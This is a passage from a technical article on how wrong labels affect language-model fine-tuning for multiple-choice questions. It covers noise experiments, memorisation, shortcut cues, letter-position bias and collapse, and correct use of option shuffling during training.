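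These figures compare pure rules, but a trained model can combine them, following the content where the evidence is strong and favouring A elsewhere. The annotator's habit also narrows the correct option's lead over A, so a smaller bias towards A is enough to change the model's answer. If more than 50% of the labels are careless, always answering A matches more labels than answering every question correctly would.

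### What noise costs in fine-tuning

Li and Sen (2026), in *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning*, compared wrong labels with errors in the input. They fine-tuned GPT-2 (124 million parameters), Qwen2-0.5B and Llama-2-7B to classify reviews as positive or negative, answer questions about a passage and translate English into French. They corrupted the training data at rates of 20%, 30% and 40% and tested on clean examples. The scores below are accuracy for the reviews and F1, which measures word overlap with the right answer, for the questions.

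| Task and model | Clean | Wrong labels, 20% | Wrong labels, 30% | Wrong labels, 40% | Typing errors, 40% | Grammar errors, 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, GPT-2 | 91.3 | 90.7 | 88.8 | 75.5 | 90.9 | 91.4 |
| Reviews, Qwen2 | 94.4 | 90.7 | 81.6 | 57.7 | 94.2 | 94.3 |
| Reviews, Llama-2 | 94.1 | 91.6 | 95.1 | 85.1 | 94.1 | 93.8 |
| Questions, GPT-2 | 35.5 | 33.7 | 32.6 | 31.6 | 44.0 | 35.7 |
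| Questions, Qwen2 | 68.0 | 60.9 | 51.9 | 49.7 | 69.6 | 70.6 |
| Questions, Llama-2 | 85.7 | 79.0 | 52.2 | 73.9 | 83.7 | 86.5 |

Wrong labels did far more damage than errors in the input, which sometimes coincided with slightly better scores. The comparison is uneven, though, because typing errors changed a single character in about 10% of the words, which leaves most texts readable, while a wrong label replaced the whole target. The reviews also had only two possible labels, so every wrong label favored the opposite answer. Translation suffered less in the larger models. Llama-2's score on BLEU, a standard translation metric, fell from 52.0 to 50.4.

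Individual cells in the table are not very reliable. For example, Llama-2 scored higher on the reviews when 30% of the labels were wrong than when none were, and it scored much lower on the questions with 30% wrong labels than with 40%.

LoRA did not protect GPT-2 either. With 40% wrong labels on the reviews, GPT-2 scored 73.9% with LoRA and 75.5% when Li and Sen trained all its weights. Developers therefore can't count on the benefit that Kim and colleagues (2024) reported. They found that methods that train few parameters were generally more robust at noise rates of 20% to 60%, and they thought this was because having fewer trainable parameters limits memorisation.

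Khan and Misri (2026) ran an experiment closer to multiple choice in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*. They used Laya, a model of about 395 million parameters that reads a message and a question with named options, then returns a probability for each option without generating text. A language model wrote 2,818 training examples, such as support tickets to route to a department, and 1,065 test items. Khan and Misri then replaced some training labels, either at random or with the "confusable" option, which is the wrong option that models trained on clean labels rated most probable. For comparison, they used the same labels to train a simple classifier on word and character counts.

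| Training labels | Laya's accuracy | Word-count classifier | Laya's mean confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 86.9% | 85.9% | +6.6 points |
| 10% wrong, random | 86.7% | 82.8% | −4.6 |
| 20% wrong, random | 83.5% | 79.1% | −12.3 |
| 40% wrong, random | 78.1% | 66.4% | −24.3 |
| 20% wrong, confusable | 79.4% | 75.8% | −7.2 |

At the same 20% error rate, confusable errors lowered Laya's score by 7.4 points and random errors lowered it by 3.4. The gap could arise because the confusable wrong labels are consistent within each class, or because they fall on an option the model was already likely to choose by mistake. The experiment doesn't separate these causes. Khan and Misri also chose the confusable options by looking at the test items, which may exaggerate the gap. The result at 10% is compatible with a loss of up to 1.7 points.

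Under random noise at 20% and 40%, the word-count classifier lost about twice as much as Laya. That fits the idea that knowledge from earlier training makes a model less sensitive to wrong labels, although the two systems also differ in many other ways.

Noise also raises the number of examples a developer needs. Laya reached 82% accuracy with about 859 clean examples but needed about 2,149 when 20% of the labels were wrong at random. For 78%, it needed 442 clean examples or 1,413 noisy ones. With the noisy labels, it did not reach 84% even with the full set. Khan and Misri estimate that the full set was only as useful as about 1,098 clean examples with random errors and 455 with confusable ones.

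Wrong labels harm the model beyond reducing the number of correct examples. The 20% runs had 548 wrong labels, and removing them all would have left 2,270 correct examples. In a separate run, training on 2,108 clean examples gave 87.0%, as good as training on the full clean set.

Each noisy setting had only one run, and the test items came from the same generator as the training examples, so the counts are a rough guide at best. Khan and Misri's results show how much wrong labels reduce accuracy. They shuffled the options throughout training and did not measure reliance on position, so the results do not show whether wrong labels make a model favour one letter.

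### When a model starts to memorise

Random errors stop cancelling out once a model fits each wrong label separately. A large network can do this by memorizing individual answers if it trains on the same data enough times.

*An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks* (2026) followed this process in multilayer perceptrons, a basic type of neural network, with 20% to 80% of the labels wrong. After five passes, the networks had memorised at most 3% of the wrong labels and still predicted the true label for 96% of the mislabelled examples at the lowest noise rate and 83% at the highest. Test accuracy peaked between passes 3 and 6. Memorisation began around passes 10 to 12 and reached its halfway point around passes 18 to 23, while test accuracy declined.

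Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, found the opposite order at the start of training. They trained two-layer networks mainly on modular addition, in which sums wrap around at 113, and replaced some answers with random wrong ones. Accuracy on the wrong labels rose before accuracy on the right ones. The gap was modest, but it appeared with several optimizers and also in a three-layer network trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits.

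Liu and Lu argue that a mislabelled example can affect an update more than a correctly labelled one, which agrees with the gradient formula in the previous section. However, they computed each update from the whole training set, whereas developers usually fine-tune language models on small batches. Their result gives reason to doubt that models always learn wrong labels last, but it does not show that language models learn them first.

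Liu and Lu's networks also learned the rule for addition when 80% of the labels were wrong, but memorised errors kept them from applying it reliably in their answers. Keeping only the strongest frequency in each neuron's weights restored near-perfect test accuracy. This worked because Liu and Lu could use the mathematics of modular addition to decide which frequencies to keep. When they selected useful neurons without that knowledge, accuracy improved much less.

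Tänzer and colleagues (2022) described fitting, settling and memorisation phases when the language model BERT trains on noisy labels for names in text. The pass at which memorisation begins depends on the model, the learning rate and the data, so the figures for small networks do not apply to a language model trained for three or six passes. A developer could find this pass by planting a few known errors in the training file and checking after each pass how many the model reproduces. Copies of the same wrong label, which shuffling can create, would give the model more chances to memorise it.

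### Does noise push models towards shortcuts?

Wrong labels make a question's content a worse predictor of the recorded answer, but they need not make a shortcut cue, such as option position, less predictive. A model trained on these labels should therefore rely more on the cue and less on the content.

Whether this follows depends on what the cue tracks. Suppose a rule picks the truly correct option on a share $r$ of four-option questions, and random noise makes a share $e$ of the labels wrong. If the noise is independent of the rule, the rule matches the recorded label on a share

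$$m = \frac14 + \left(r-\frac14\right)\left(1-\frac{4e}{3}\right)$$

of the questions. Noise multiplies every rule's advantage over chance by the same factor. At $e = 30\%$, the factor is 0.6. Perfect content knowledge falls from 100% to 70%, and a cue that finds the correct option half the time, such as choosing the longest, falls from 50% to 40%. Random noise therefore gives this cue no relative advantage.

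The cue gains an advantage over content when it matches the recorded label even where that label is wrong. The annotator's preference for the first option makes position such a cue, and a reward score attached to whichever option someone had marked would be another. *Freeze then Train* (2022) analyzes a similar case mathematically. In its model, the labels depend noisily on content, and the cue depends noisily on the labels. Roughly, ordinary training is guaranteed to learn useful content features only when the noise in the content is smaller than the noise in the cue.

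The formula describes averages over unlimited data, but training files are limited. Qiao and Low (2024), in *Understanding Domain Generalization*, analysed finite samples and concluded that label noise worsens the effect of misleading correlations under ordinary training. In synthetic experiments, algorithms designed to generalise to new kinds of data were less affected. On real benchmarks, robustness to label noise did not reliably lead to better performance, and Qiao and Low suspect the problem may be less pronounced in practice.

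Input noise differs from label noise because the labels stay correct. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (Li, Gai and Zhang, 2026) studied input noise with Colored-MNIST, a set of digit images in which color is a shortcut for the digit's class. The networks learned color quickly and came to rely mainly on the digit's shape later. Adding random noise to the images increased the reliance on color, and training on smaller batches reduced it.

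One theory treats each training example as a player in a game. Each example's gradient strengthens either the part of the network that detects the content or the part that detects the shortcut, and the example's payoff is the reduction in its own loss. Examples drift towards the strategy with the higher payoff. Under the theory's assumptions, updates from the full training set favour the shortcut, while the randomness of small batches helps the network move from the shortcut to the content. A related theorem describes how input noise can obscure a weak signal, so if the content is a weaker signal than the shortcut, noise can obscure the content first.

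The theory assumes that separate parts of the network handle the content and the shortcut, and that each example has exactly one of each, which may not be true of fine-tuned language models. Typing errors, the nearest equivalent to noisy images in Li and Sen's work, barely changed accuracy. But Li and Sen did not test for shortcuts, so their result does not contradict the one on images. A finding about blurred digits also does not justify choosing a smaller batch to counter wrong answer keys.

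The arithmetic supports the claim that label noise favours shortcuts when the noise is systematic, and the finite-sample theory and synthetic experiments support it when the noise is random. The language-model experiments described here measured accuracy, which cannot show whether the claim is true.

### Stopping early, and filtering or correcting labels

If a model learns general patterns before it memorises random errors, stopping training between the two phases should preserve most of what is useful. Early stopping is much less promising against errors that form an easy rule. On Colored-MNIST, it would have kept the networks in the phase when they relied on color. Longer training is not a reliable fix either, since *Complexity Matters* (2024) found that easy misleading features slow the learning of content and remain in the network after it has learned the content well.

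Developers usually decide when to stop training by checking accuracy on held-out examples. If the careless annotator from the example above also labelled those, the check can select the wrong model. A model with a true accuracy of 50%, whose errors fall evenly on the wrong options, would score 40% against the annotator's labels, while a model that always answers A would score 55% despite a true accuracy of 25%. Shuffling the held-out options would lower the second model's score to 25% and restore the correct ranking, unless the annotator's habit also left a surface cue.

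Filtering by loss has a similar weakness. Methods like that of Han and colleagues (2018) discard examples with high loss early in training, because correct labels tend to have lower losses at that stage. Suppose a model trained on the annotator's file has so far learned only how often each letter appears, giving A a probability of 0.55 and the others 0.15 each. Its loss is 0.60 on every example labelled A and 1.90 on the rest. But all the wrong labels are at A, so keeping the 55% of examples with the lowest loss would discard only correct labels and raise the error rate from 30% to about 55%.

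A developer can keep all the examples and use a loss that gives improbable targets less weight. *Beyond Log Likelihood* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) compared cross-entropy with a loss of $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives the target. This loss multiplies cross-entropy's gradient on the target's logit by $p$. After fine-tuning on mathematics, where the model already predicted the training text well, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 36.5% with the new loss and 22.7% with cross-entropy. The two losses performed about equally on medical questions, and cross-entropy did better on unfamiliar text puzzles.

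These experiments did not include deliberately wrong labels, so the protection against label noise is an inference. The loss would reduce the influence of any label the model considers unlikely, whether that label is wrong or just new to the model. It could also entrench an existing bias toward certain answer letters. If a model gives C a probability of 0.01, an example with C as its answer produces a gradient only a hundredth as large as it would under cross-entropy.

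Correcting labels can save examples that a filter would throw away. Ye and colleagues first fine-tune a classifier and flag examples that stay far from others with the same label in the model's internal representation. They then use the labels of each example's nearest neighbours to pick one or more likely candidates, and train a second model to recover the true label. This improved the performance of BERT classifiers trained on language-model labels by about 7% on average.

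The method assumes that texts of the same class resemble each other. That is reasonable for topics, but two exam questions whose answer is C usually have nothing in common. A developer would have to compare questions together with their options. Even then, the method would accept a wrong label if similar questions shared the same error.

Khan and Misri had the language model that wrote their examples answer them again without seeing the intended labels, and they kept an example only if the two answers agreed. This check cannot catch an error that the model makes both times. A model from another family later disagreed with 3.5% of the test labels. In 16 of its 33 disagreements over named options, it chose the option that Laya models were most likely to confuse with the recorded one, compared with about 9 expected by chance. A stricter count gave 11, so this tendency is uncertain.

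Human checks can target particular kinds of error. If the annotator in the example relabelled a sample of questions with the options in a new order, many of the careless marks would fall on different answers, revealing the habit. An annotator who misunderstood the subject would choose the same wrong answer in both orders, so only someone who knows the subject, or a reliable outside source, could reveal the error.

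## Why a model can settle on one option when the positions are balanced

If the correct answers fall equally on A, B, C and D and the wrong labels are random, the recorded answers are balanced too. A model that always answers A then matches only 25% of them, which makes it puzzling that fine-tuning could produce such a model. One explanation is that when the content gives almost no signal, a tiny preference left over from earlier training is enough to determine which letter has the highest probability. This can happen even if training doesn't reward the constant answer. Some training methods do reward it, and they produce a deeper collapse.

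### What a small preference costs

Suppose a model has learned nothing about which option is correct. With four options and balanced labels, its cross-entropy loss is lowest when it gives each letter a probability of 0.25, and that loss is $\ln 4$, or 1.386. If its raw score for A is higher than the others by $s$, the average loss becomes

$$L(s) = \ln(e^s + 3) - \frac{s}{4}.$$

The figures below follow from this formula. They are arithmetic, not measurements.

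| Preference for A, $s$ | Probability of A | Loss above $\ln 4$ | Questions answered A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 25.4% | 0.00004 | 100% |
| 0.2 | 28.9% | 0.004 | 100% |
| 1 | 47.5% | 0.11 | 100% |
| 4 | 94.8% | 1.67 | 100% |

In the last column, the tester takes the model's most probable letter, as researchers usually do. The model therefore answers A every time, however small its preference for A. If the tester instead drew a letter at random according to the model's probabilities, a preference of 0.2 would produce A on only 29% of questions.

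Balanced labels push against the preference only weakly. The average update lowers the score of A in proportion to its excess probability, which is 0.039 when $s$ is 0.2. But about 37% of random batches of 16 questions have five or more recorded answers at A, and the update from such a batch strengthens the preference. The preference could therefore drift during training. If it moved from slightly favouring A to slightly favouring C, the model's answers would switch from all A to all C while the loss barely changed.

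A complete collapse also requires the model to prefer the same letter on every question. A model that slightly prefers A on some questions and C on others would spread its answers across letters, even with no knowledge of the subject.

### How much signal the noise leaves

Random noise reduces the margin by which the content favours one option. Let $\eta$ be the share of labels that are wrong, spread evenly over the wrong options. A model that knows the correct answer and has learned the noise rate gives that answer a probability of $1-\eta$ and each wrong option $\eta/(K-1)$. Its margin is

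$$m = \ln \frac{(1-\eta)(K-1)}{\eta}.$$

The margin is smaller at any noise rate when the model is less confident in the correct answer. The table gives the ideal margin for four options when the model's confidence in the correct answer is 100%, 70% or 40%, with the rest split evenly among the other three.

| Wrong labels | Certain | 70% sure | 40% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | no limit | 1.95 | 0.69 |
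| 10% | 3.30 | 1.67 | 0.61 |
| 30% | 1.95 | 1.18 | 0.44 |
| 60% | 0.69 | 0.44 | 0.15 |
| 75% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A preference of 0.2 changes the answer only where the margin is below 0.2. At 30% noise, it would change none of these answers, even where the model's confidence is 40%. Random noise at ordinary rates therefore does not explain position collapse by itself. The model must also have very little information about the questions, have learned much less from the training data than in the ideal case, or have a stronger preference. A preference of 1 would override every margin in the 40% column and all three margins at 60% noise.

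A developer can check for this kind of collapse by looking at the probabilities the model assigns to each answer letter. If the model always answers A but gives it a probability of about 0.3, and the loss on balanced questions is close to 1.39, the collapse is shallow. A model that gives A a probability of 0.97 on the same questions would have a loss of about 3.5, and ordinary training on balanced labels would strongly correct that preference.

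### Where the preference comes from

Models have letter preferences before any fine-tuning on multiple-choice data. In *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) tested 20 models. On 1,000 MMLU questions with 250 correct answers at each letter, Llama 30B chose A 34.6% of the time and D 15.8%. GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured C, choosing it 32.3% of the time. Llama models of different sizes favoured different letters despite being trained on the same data, so the letter counts in that data probably don't explain the preferences on their own. Zheng and colleagues suspect a complex interaction between the data, its order, the size of the model and the training settings.

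They also tried to separate a preference for letters from a preference for positions. First they shuffled the printed letters, so that a list might run B, D, A, C, to break the fixed link between letter and position. Then they removed the letters. In each case, they grouped questions by the letter of the correct answer and calculated the standard deviation of accuracy across the groups. For GPT-3.5 Turbo on MMLU, this was 5.5 points with the normal list, 5.1 with shuffled letters and 1.0 without letters. They concluded that a prior preference for certain letters was a primary cause and that position preference was weaker and less regular.

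The conclusion does not hold for every model. For Llama 2 13B and 70B, the imbalance rose slightly on two of the three benchmarks when the letters were removed. Without the letters, GPT-3.5 Turbo also had to write out the chosen option, so part of the drop may come from the new answer format.

To correct the preference, Zheng and colleagues developed PriDe, which treats the model's probability for a letter as the product of a letter prior and a belief about the content. In logarithms,

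$$\log P(d_i \mid q, \pi) = \log P_{\text{prior}}(d_i \mid q) + \log P_{\text{content}}(o_{\pi(i)} \mid q) + \text{constant},$$

where $d_i$ is the letter at position $i$, $q$ the question and $o_{\pi(i)}$ the option that order $\pi$ places beside that letter. The constant is the same for every letter in a given prompt. PriDe shows a small sample of questions, for example 5%, in all $K$ rotations and averages each letter's log-probability. Every option has appeared once beside every letter, so the content adds the same amount to each average and the remaining differences measure the prior. If A averages 0.2 higher than the other letters, PriDe divides the probability of A by 1.22, relative to the others, on all remaining questions.

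PriDe assumes that the model's belief about an option does not depend on the order and that its letter prior depends only on the question. It also can't separate a letter prior from a position preference, because A always comes first, as Zheng and colleagues acknowledge. Jeong et al. (2025) instead measured the preference without content, by giving models many meaningless prompts and recording which positions they chose.

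Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, tested PriDe on 41 open-weight models and 12 benchmarks, showing each question in every rotation. On questions with at least three options, moving all the correct answers from one letter to another changed accuracy by up to 16.7 points on average, and PriDe reduced this to 9.6. But the flip rate stayed the same and accuracy rose by only 0.5 points. PriDe subtracts the same average prior from every question, so it cannot remove a preference that varies between questions, nor can it supply knowledge that the model lacks. If a collapsed model has no content signal, removing its letter preference would spread its answers across the letters but leave accuracy at chance.

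Another correction multiplies each option's probability in the original order by its probability in the reversed order. In the same experiments, this removed about a third of the flips and raised accuracy by 2.8 points, but the share of questions on which the model gave the same wrong answer in every order rose by 6.2 points. The correction also only partly fixes a model that always answers A, because the first option gains from the preference in the original order and the last option gains equally in the reversed order, so the two tie ahead of the middle options. Using a full set of rotations would cancel the preference.

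A leftover preference for one letter has more effect when the model only weakly links letters to their contents. To answer with a letter, a model has to identify the right option and then produce the symbol printed beside it. A model that does the first step well but the second badly will score the letters similarly even though it knows the answer. Robinson and colleagues found that GPT-2's answers agreed little more than the minimum when the options were reordered. This fits the description, although GPT-2 may also have lacked the knowledge. A later section covers a training loss that Xue and colleagues designed to strengthen the link.

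### Do order effects grow with uncertainty?

If small margins let a preference decide the answer, reordering the options should mostly change answers about which the model is unsure. Ok and colleagues found this pattern when they measured the gap in probability between the two leading options in the original order. In the median combination of model and benchmark, about 85% of the time, a question whose answer changed under rotation had a smaller gap than one whose answer did not. The figure was still 70% when the comparison group contained only questions that the model got wrong in every order, so the pattern does not merely reflect the difference between questions the model gets right and questions it gets wrong.

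On four-option tests, the answers that changed also leaned towards the letters that each model's estimated prior favoured, which fits this explanation. The median similarity between the changes and the prior was 0.87, where 1 means the same direction, compared with −0.10 when Ok and colleagues assigned the prior to the wrong letters.

One example is a question about which type of energy a radiator gives off. Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, answered A in all four rotations of the options, so it was right only when "heat" came first. In the other three orders, "heat" had probabilities of 0.44, 0.44 and 0.32, while the option at A had 0.56, 0.56 and 0.68. The model strongly favored "heat" based on its content, but its preference for A was slightly stronger.

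Ok and colleagues point out that these results are correlations. The gap they measured also includes the letter preference as well as the content margin, because it comes from only one option order. If content and preference both favour A, the gap looks large even when the content signal is weak.

Labruna, Gallo and Da San Martino, in *Positional Bias in Binary Question Answering*, varied the uncertainty directly. They gave five models 7,609 Italian questions with two possible answers. At low uncertainty, the prompt included a passage containing the answer. At medium uncertainty, they removed the passage. At high uncertainty, both answers were irrelevant to the question, and they arbitrarily counted one as correct. The table gives accuracy with the correct answer first minus accuracy with it second, in percentage points.

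| Model | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | +9.4 | +37.4 | +54.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 | +2.1 | +15.3 | +35.4 |
| Gemma-3-12B | +1.1 | +3.3 | −17.9 |
| Gemini 2 | +1.7 | −6.9 | −26.6 |
| Phi-4 | +1.1 | −12.4 | +41.7 |

The gap was larger at the high level than at the low level for every model, as the account predicts. But a single fixed preference for each model cannot explain the direction of the gap. Phi-4 favoured the second answer at the medium level and the first at the high level. On pairs of persuasive messages from Reddit, all five models did better when the more persuasive message came second, including Llama, which strongly favoured the first answer elsewhere. The kind of question or the wording of the prompt evidently affects which position a model prefers.

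Labruna and colleagues describe the growth as exponential, but three levels of uncertainty are too few to establish that. Some of the gap also comes from unreadable replies. At the medium level, Llama gave 507 of these when the correct answer came first and 2,026 when it came second, and the scores appear to count them as wrong.

Khan, L and Misri (2026), in *Bits or permutations?*, weakened Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-1.7B by storing their weights less precisely, as people do to save memory. They then tested the models on 1,200 four-option questions, with the options in several orders. To measure how unevenly the models chose letters, they calculated the share of answers that would have to change for each letter to be chosen equally often. With four options, this share cannot exceed 0.75.

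| Qwen3-0.6B | Accuracy, one order | Letter imbalance | Accuracy, average of four orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 16 bits per weight | 49.4% | 0.15 | 54.8% |
| Rounded to 4 bits | 35.1% | 0.53 | 47.8% |
| Rounded to 3 bits | 25.4% | 0.62 | 26.0% |
| Random noise equal to 4-bit rounding, first draw | 38.6% | 0.15 | 45.4% |
| Random noise equal to 4-bit rounding, second draw | 33.4% | 0.37 | 44.5% |

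At 4 bits, the model had lost much of its accuracy and chose its letters very unevenly. If the whole excess fell on one letter, the model chose that letter on 78% of questions. Averaging the probabilities over four rotations of the options cancelled much of this preference and raised accuracy by 12.6 points, so the model still had a substantial content signal that the preference had hidden. In one example, the 4-bit model answered A in all four rotations of a question about what is useful in a power failure, but the average correctly favoured "flashlights and extra batteries". Khan and colleagues picked this item by a rule that required the average to be right, so it illustrates the mechanism but doesn't show how common it is. At 3 bits, averaging recovered almost no accuracy because the content signal was gone.

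The two random-noise runs show that a weak content signal does not determine how large the imbalance will be. Both runs damaged the weights by the same amount, but one produced no more imbalance than the original model had. In a similar pair of runs at the 3-bit level, accuracy was near 25% in both, but the imbalance was 0.45 in one and 0.24 in the other. So a model with almost no content signal can still spread its answers over several letters, presumably because its remaining preferences differ from question to question. Khan and colleagues describe the comparison between rounding and random noise as inconclusive because the two noise runs differed so much from each other.

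Results from models near chance also suggest that a changed answer isn't always evidence of a letter preference. In *Maya a1* (2026), Laya changed its answer on 36.4% of questions in languages where it was close to guessing, compared with 19.7% in English. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) reports that small models changed 25% to 30% of their answers on the American law-school admission test when the options moved, while leading models changed 0.5% to 6.2%. The small models gained about as many correct answers as they lost, and the study found no systematic preference for a position.

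In *Position Bias is Hidden Behind Ceiling Effects*, Tamba (2026) tested four commercial models on five MMLU subjects with the options in every order, and found statistically detectable position bias only where accuracy was between roughly 60% and 95%. The upper limit makes sense, because a model that is nearly always right leaves few questions for a preference to decide. Tamba therefore describes the strongest models, which showed no visible bias, as "not measurable, not unbiased". The lower limit makes this the hardest result to reconcile with the account, which predicts the strongest effects where models know least.

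Tamba attributes the lower limit to the processing load, which masks the differences between subjects. Sample size may also have contributed, since the 24,000 model calls amount to about 50 questions per subject for each model if every question had 24 orders. The limit is not general, because Qwen3-0.6B had a clear imbalance at 35% accuracy. A preference can affect more answers when accuracy is low, but whether it shows in the letter counts depends on how strong and uniform it is.

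These experiments support the idea that preferences show up when content signals are weak. None of them involved fine-tuning a model on wrong labels, so extending the idea to a model trained on noisy multiple-choice data is an inference.

### When training rewards agreement

A model can also collapse because the training method strengthens whichever letter the model already chooses most often. Test-time reinforcement learning, for example, trains a model on questions without an answer key. The model answers each question several times, and the method rewards answers that agree with the majority. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (Hwang and Hwang, 2026) analyses why such training collapses and how to stop it.

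In the simplest version, the reward for a letter is the probability that another sample from the model gives the same letter. If $p_i$ is the probability of letter $i$, the update depends on how far that reward exceeds the average:

$$p_i - \sum_j p_j^2.$$

With ten options and a preference of 0.2 for A, the probability of A is 11.9% and that of each other letter is 9.8%. The reward for A is also 11.9%, which is 1.9 points above the average reward of 10.0%. Training therefore makes A more probable, which raises its reward further and creates a feedback loop. Ordinary fine-tuning on balanced labels would slowly reduce the preference instead, because A's probability is already above its 10% share of the labels.

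Hwang and Hwang tested this on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with 64 ten-option questions from MMLU-Pro. The model answered with a single letter, and at each training step they sampled 16 letters for each of 32 questions. They used a single LoRA adapter for all the questions. They also added a term with adjustable strength $c$ that pulled the letters back towards equal probability.

The theory gives two thresholds for $c$ in this set-up. Below 0.0875, only collapsed states are stable, and above 0.2431, only states that spread probability over many letters are stable. Between the thresholds, the outcome depends on where training starts. Under the simplifying assumption that the other letters are equally probable, preventing collapse requires a $c$ of about 0.16 when the leading letter has 20% of the probability and 0.20 when it has 30%. When the leading letter has half or more, preventing collapse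 requires the full 0.2431, almost three times the value required when probability is spread evenly over the letters.

A collapsed model is hard to correct because it rarely produces any other letter to reward. If one letter has a probability of 99%, all 16 samples are identical about 85% of the time, and identical rewards give no update. When another letter appears, it differs from the majority and gets a lower reward, so the update makes it even rarer. Raising the sampling temperature, which makes the model's choices more random, changes how fast the collapse happens but does not prevent it.

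The experiments largely matched the predictions. The model collapsed at a strength of 0.06 and kept its answers spread out at 0.26 and 0.30. In between, the result varied with the starting state, the random seed and the learning rate. When Hwang and Hwang slowly raised the strength for an already collapsed model, in all four runs it recovered at the upper threshold or within one evaluation of it. When they held the strength fixed, it recovered somewhat below the threshold.

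The theory treats each question separately and predicts that the model will settle on whichever option it initially favoured for that question. In the experiment, the model settled on the same letter for most questions, and some collapsed questions later switched letters together with the rest. Hwang and Hwang attribute this to the adapter shared by all the questions. A general preference for one letter raises agreement on all 64 questions at once, which may make it easier to learn than a separate answer for each. Shared weights could also turn scattered leftover preferences into a common one in ordinary fine-tuning, though this experiment did not test that.

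The pull towards equal probability also cannot correct a wrong majority. It treats all letters alike, so in the theory it lowers the leading letter's probability without changing which letter leads. Correcting the majority requires information that distinguishes right answers from wrong ones, such as labels or a program that checks the answers.

These results come from one small model trained without an answer key, so they do not explain collapse in a model fine-tuned only on recorded answers. They are relevant if a developer replaces doubtful labels with the model's own majority answers and trains on those, because the new labels would reflect its letter preference. The probabilities a model gives each letter help distinguish the two cases. If ordinary training has left a model without a content signal, it should give its preferred letter only slightly more than an equal share of the probability,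 whereas a model trained on agreement among its own answers gives that letter nearly all of it.

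## Shuffling the options during training

Option shuffling reorders a question's options and updates the label to match, so that an option's position no longer predicts the label. The letters stay in order from A to D. Developers usually reshuffle the options each time a question repeats during training.

The program shuffles the options at random, regardless of their content, so the recorded answer is equally likely to land at each of the $K$ positions. Any rule for picking a letter that doesn't depend on the options' content, such as "always A" or "C for history, A for biology", therefore matches only $1/K$ of the labels in the long run, even if some of the labels are wrong.

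### Fresh orders, rotations or every order

The easiest method is to shuffle the file once and keep that order throughout training. This balances the answer key, but each question keeps the same target letter in every pass, so the model can memorise the letter without reading the options. *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO* (2026) describes existing supervised remedies as relying mostly on static augmentation like this or on distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs.

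Reshuffling the options in each pass takes no extra compute. With four options, a letter memorised in one pass is then right only a quarter of the time in the next. Shuffling balances the correct answers across the letters only approximately. With 2,000 questions, the share at each letter typically varies by about one percentage point, and a particular correct option has a 42% chance of never coming first in three passes.

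Rotation and full permutation make the balance exact for every question, but they multiply the training data.

| Method | Rows per pass, 1,000 questions with 4 options | With 10 options | What it balances |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shuffle, kept throughout | 1,000 | 1,000 | Positions and neighbours, on average over the file |
| Fresh random order each pass | 1,000 | 1,000 | The same, with the target letter usually changing between passes |
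| All rotations | 4,000 | 10,000 | Positions, exactly for each question |
| All orders | 24,000 | 3.6 billion | Positions and neighbours, exactly for each question |

Rotation has a weakness because it mostly keeps neighbouring options together. If the question writers tended to put the most tempting wrong option directly after the correct one, three of the four rotations would preserve that order, and a model could learn to find the tempting option and choose the one before it. Across all 24 orders, the correct option comes directly before the tempting one in only six, and each of the other two wrong options also does so in six.

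A better set of four orders removes this cue without using more orders than rotation. If the options are numbered 1 to 4, the orders 1-2-4-3, 2-3-1-4, 3-4-2-1 and 4-1-3-2 put each option in every position once and directly after every other option once.

Even the order of options that a model considers unlikely can affect its answer. Huang, Teng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Consider, Then Choose* on 600 questions with 20 options each. They kept the three options that the model rated highest in place and reordered only the other 17. This changed 15.3% of the answers of Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and 6.0% of those of Google's Gemma 4 12B. Reordering only the top three changed about as many, 14.0% and 7.2%. Neither model was fine-tuned for the task, but the result is a reason to shuffle all the options in training rather than only move the correct one.

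Using every order of the options is practical only for short lists. Guda, Francis and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Selection Bias in LLMs*, reduced the computation by processing the question text once and reusing the result for each order. This saved up to 54.4% of the tokens when they averaged a model's answers over many orders. They used the same technique to fine-tune a model for consistency without labels, but still sampled at most 24 orders for questions with more than four options.

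With four options, training on every order of each question once takes as much compute as 24 passes with fresh random orders. Those 24 random passes would show the model about 15 of the 24 orders of each question on average. A developer who plans only a few passes will therefore usually do best with fresh random orders. Exact balance is more useful for a small test set, where chance imbalances matter more.

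### Errors that break the procedure

The worst error is to shuffle the options without updating the label. With four options, the recorded letter then marks the correct answer a quarter of the time and each wrong answer equally often. This is equivalent to random noise that makes 75% of the labels wrong, the level at which the labels carry no information about the options' content.

Shuffling can break options that refer to other options. "All of the above" makes no sense at the top of a list, and "both B and C" refers to the wrong options once B and C have moved. The developer can keep "all of the above" last, rewrite "both B and C" to name the content of those options, or leave the question unshuffled. But if "all of the above" is usually correct when it appears, and always appears last, the model can still learn to choose it by its wording and its position.

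Reasoning targets cause a similar problem. If the reasoning ends with "so C is the best choice" and shuffling has moved the correct answer to B, the training example contradicts itself. The developer has to update every option letter in the reasoning or have the reasoning refer to options by their content. The same goes for hints, worked solutions and questions that mention a letter.

Other options have a natural order, such as dates, quantities or levels of urgency. Shuffling them does not make the label wrong, but it may make the question harder to read. The trainer in the *Maya a1* study shuffled the options of ordinary choice questions and left the urgency scale in order.

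Two further mistakes are easy to miss because the training file looks normal. If the program uses the same random order for every question, an answer key with 75% of its answers at C will still have 75% at one letter. And if the developer makes the reordered copies before splitting the data into training and test sets, copies of the same question can end up in both, and the test score will partly reflect memorization.

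A developer can find most of these errors by converting each target letter back into the text of its option, comparing that text with the answer in the original file, and counting how often each letter appears. These checks don't detect contradictory reasoning, so someone also has to read a sample of the rows.

### Repeated labels

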